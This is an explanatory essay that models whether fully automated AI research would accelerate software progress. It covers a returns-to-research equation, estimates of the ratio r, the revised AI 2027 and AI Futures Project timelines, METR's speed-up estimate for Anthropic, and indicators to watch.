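Economists have a simple model for whether AI research would accelerate once AI does all of it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

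While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient provides about twice the research effort, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of software efficiency multiplies it by

2^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

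| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1.07 times the original | 0.87 times |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times | a quarter |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months | 22 months | 5 years |

The value of r also determines how fast research effort must grow to keep progress steady. Each time software doubles, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 1.8 when r is 1.2 and 2.5 when r is 0.75. With automated research, effort doubles each time software does, which is more than enough when r is 1.2 but too little when r is 0.75.

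If r is only slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually. With r at 1.2, the growth rate only doubles over ten doublings of software efficiency, a gain of about a thousandfold. In the equation, growth would eventually become infinite, but real software must reach some limit first. *AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers would run into hard limits after 5 to 10 years, so AI working 100 times as fast would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

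Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort during periods when people did the research. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They estimated that if AI could replace all human AI researchers, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Their range for r extends well below 1, so even this relatively bullish analysis allows for progress that speeds up at first and then fades.

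The supply of compute for experiments could change the answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and experimental compute matter equally, so ten times as much labour on the same computers produces only √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. If λ = 0.6 described labour and compute growing together, holding compute fixed would halve it to 0.3, and r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. More efficient software would recover part of this loss by reducing the compute that some experiments need. How large a part is one of the main disagreements about a software-driven explosion.

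### Where a plateau would enter the model

Suppose a company adopts the cycle, makes its software eight times more efficient over a few rounds, and then gets nothing more from it. In the model, this gain is three doublings of A. If r is 1.2, progress would then be about 1.23 times as fast as before (2^0.3). If r is 0.75, it would be only 0.66 times as fast, because in the model each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas.

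That assumption may be wrong for the cycle. If training on searched answers leaves just as many ideas to find, the company gains better AI researchers without making research harder. The pace of research would then rise by a factor of 8^0.6, or about 3.5, with either value of β. If r were 0.75, the pace would still decline afterwards as the researchers used up ideas. A cycle that soon reaches a plateau could therefore matter a great deal if it first makes AI much better at research.

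The plateau changes A but does not determine λ or β. Those exponents describe the whole supply of possible improvements, and the cycle is only one of them. Most estimates of r also come from years when researchers kept replacing methods that had reached their limits, so the estimates already reflect ordinary plateaus. For example, Leela's convolutional networks stopped being the best choice, but the project continued to improve with transformers.

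A plateau could still affect r indirectly. If a company relied on the cycle for most of its progress and found no comparable replacement, the difficulty of finding new ideas would increase faster than past data suggest, and β would rise. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms, and Eli Lifland lengthens his own forecast partly because synthetic data may be hard to rely on. If models can't produce good training data by searching, that assumption fails.

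Steady gains from the cycle would also not be enough to resolve forecasts of recursive self-improvement. The Hex players in Jones's experiments improved steadily with more training compute while the method stayed the same. Those results show the effect of adding compute, but not how quickly researchers would find better methods.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their minds

For their original forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each level of AI to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed no increase in training compute.

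| Step | Years for people alone (median) | Speed-up at start and end | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | about 4 | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

The forecast depends heavily on speed-ups that were partly intuitive guesses. People alone would need more than a century for the three steps, but the forecast has them taking about 13 months. The estimate for the last step is also very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human work.

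In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting method with the *AI Futures Model*, which moved the forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later. The old timelines model made a mistake about diminishing returns. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, which amounts to setting β to zero in the equation above. Correcting this mistake and assuming smaller speed-ups from early AI systems added about two years. Including the compute needed for experiments added another.

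The new model also places more emphasis on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project calculated what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took 20% longer than the last. The doublings became faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the original forecast.

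Forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

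The forecasts changed most in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a speed reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All the forecasters now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

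None of the methods they list for this forecast has a separate term for the cycle of search and distillation. The methods extrapolate research taste, the speed-ups that staff report, or the share of research tasks that AI can do. The group therefore moved its dates by years in both directions without learning much about how far the cycle can go.

### How much faster is research already?

METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, as METR thinks, its contribution on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If the acceleration is 1.4 times rather than 2, the same 80% share gives a factor of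 only about 1.3. If AI caused less than half of the doubling, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution is a factor below about 1.4.

If the higher estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers a great deal. Part of Anthropic's progress comes from additional training compute, so Cotra calculates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, this requires four to nine times as much research labour. Because the faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, though people often overestimate their own productivity.

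Research taste may be a better indicator than the amount of code that AI writes. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that how quickly AI's research taste improves was the most important influence on a fast intelligence explosion, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. By August 2026, P-Zero Research was preparing an evaluation of research taste. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable results in preliminary findings, and that the work led Lifland to expect slightly faster progress in research taste.

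In Cotra's simple model, doubling the value of each experiment has the same effect as doubling experimental compute, which multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.4. Better research taste could therefore partly overcome the shortage of compute that limits other kinds of automation.

Verifiable tasks cover only part of the skill, however. Choosing a research programme that might take years is harder to evaluate.

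### Reasons to expect less, or more

AI could become very good at tasks with clear answers and remain much weaker at open-ended ones. In their original forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to automate running experiments before it automated choosing which ones to run, partly because code is easier to evaluate, which makes it easier to generate training data for coding.

Such a gap could limit research even if AI became extremely fast at everything else. If a fifth of the work still has to happen at human speed, research as a whole can be at most five times faster. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on tasks without them. P-Zero's preliminary results have the same limitation.

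Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement", in which models help build their successors but friction keeps the gains from compounding into an explosion. Whether friction prevents acceleration depends on how the losses grow. If half of all AI research effort is always wasted, progress is about a third slower when λ is 0.6, but r stays the same. If the wasted share grows as companies run more copies, λ falls. With β at 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.45 would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow with each doubling instead of speeding up.

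Past forecasts are a reason not to be too confident in such limits. An earlier model by Davidson, which also included the automation of AI research, originally predicted that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the same model with updated figures gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

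*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that looked outdated within two months. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR soon estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had that success rate on 12-hour tasks, although with a very wide margin of error.

These mistakes are a reason to expect AI to improve faster than forecasters predict, but they are weaker evidence about r. Benchmark scores can rise quickly because of more compute, better data or more reinforcement learning, and forecasters can underestimate all of these without being wrong about diminishing returns. Forecasters also overestimate progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on measurable quantities overall than actually occurred.

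### Observations that should change a forecast

| What to watch | Suggests faster progress | Suggests slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scores over several generations with the same design and the same limit on reasoning | Each round adds about as much as the last | Gains disappear after two or three rounds |
| Problems solved within hundreds of attempts | More in each generation | Fewer, even as single attempts improve |
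| Open-ended work by models that an AI judge trained | Independent experts also see improvement | Only the judge's scores rise |
| Experimental compute needed for a given research result | Halves in less and less time | Takes longer to halve each time |
| Overall pace while compute grows at its usual rate | Keeps accelerating | Stays level although AI does more of the research |

The first three rows concern the cycle, and good results on them would make the mechanism in *AI 2027* more plausible and should bring forward forecasts of particular skills. The last two rows bear more directly on r, so they should affect forecasts of an explosion more. If AI does a growing share of the research but progress stays at about twice its old pace, ideas are becoming harder to find about as fast as AI adds research effort.

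A company whose research compute stopped growing for several months would be an especially useful test case. If its progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence that AI labour was driving the acceleration. If progress returned to its earlier pace, that would support Tadepalli's view that the extra compute had caused much of the change.

People outside the companies may see this evidence late. Ord warned in 2025 that developers who use search mainly for training could make their best models much stronger without releasing them. Anthropic's redactions also prevent other forecasters from checking the METR estimate that changed their dates the most.
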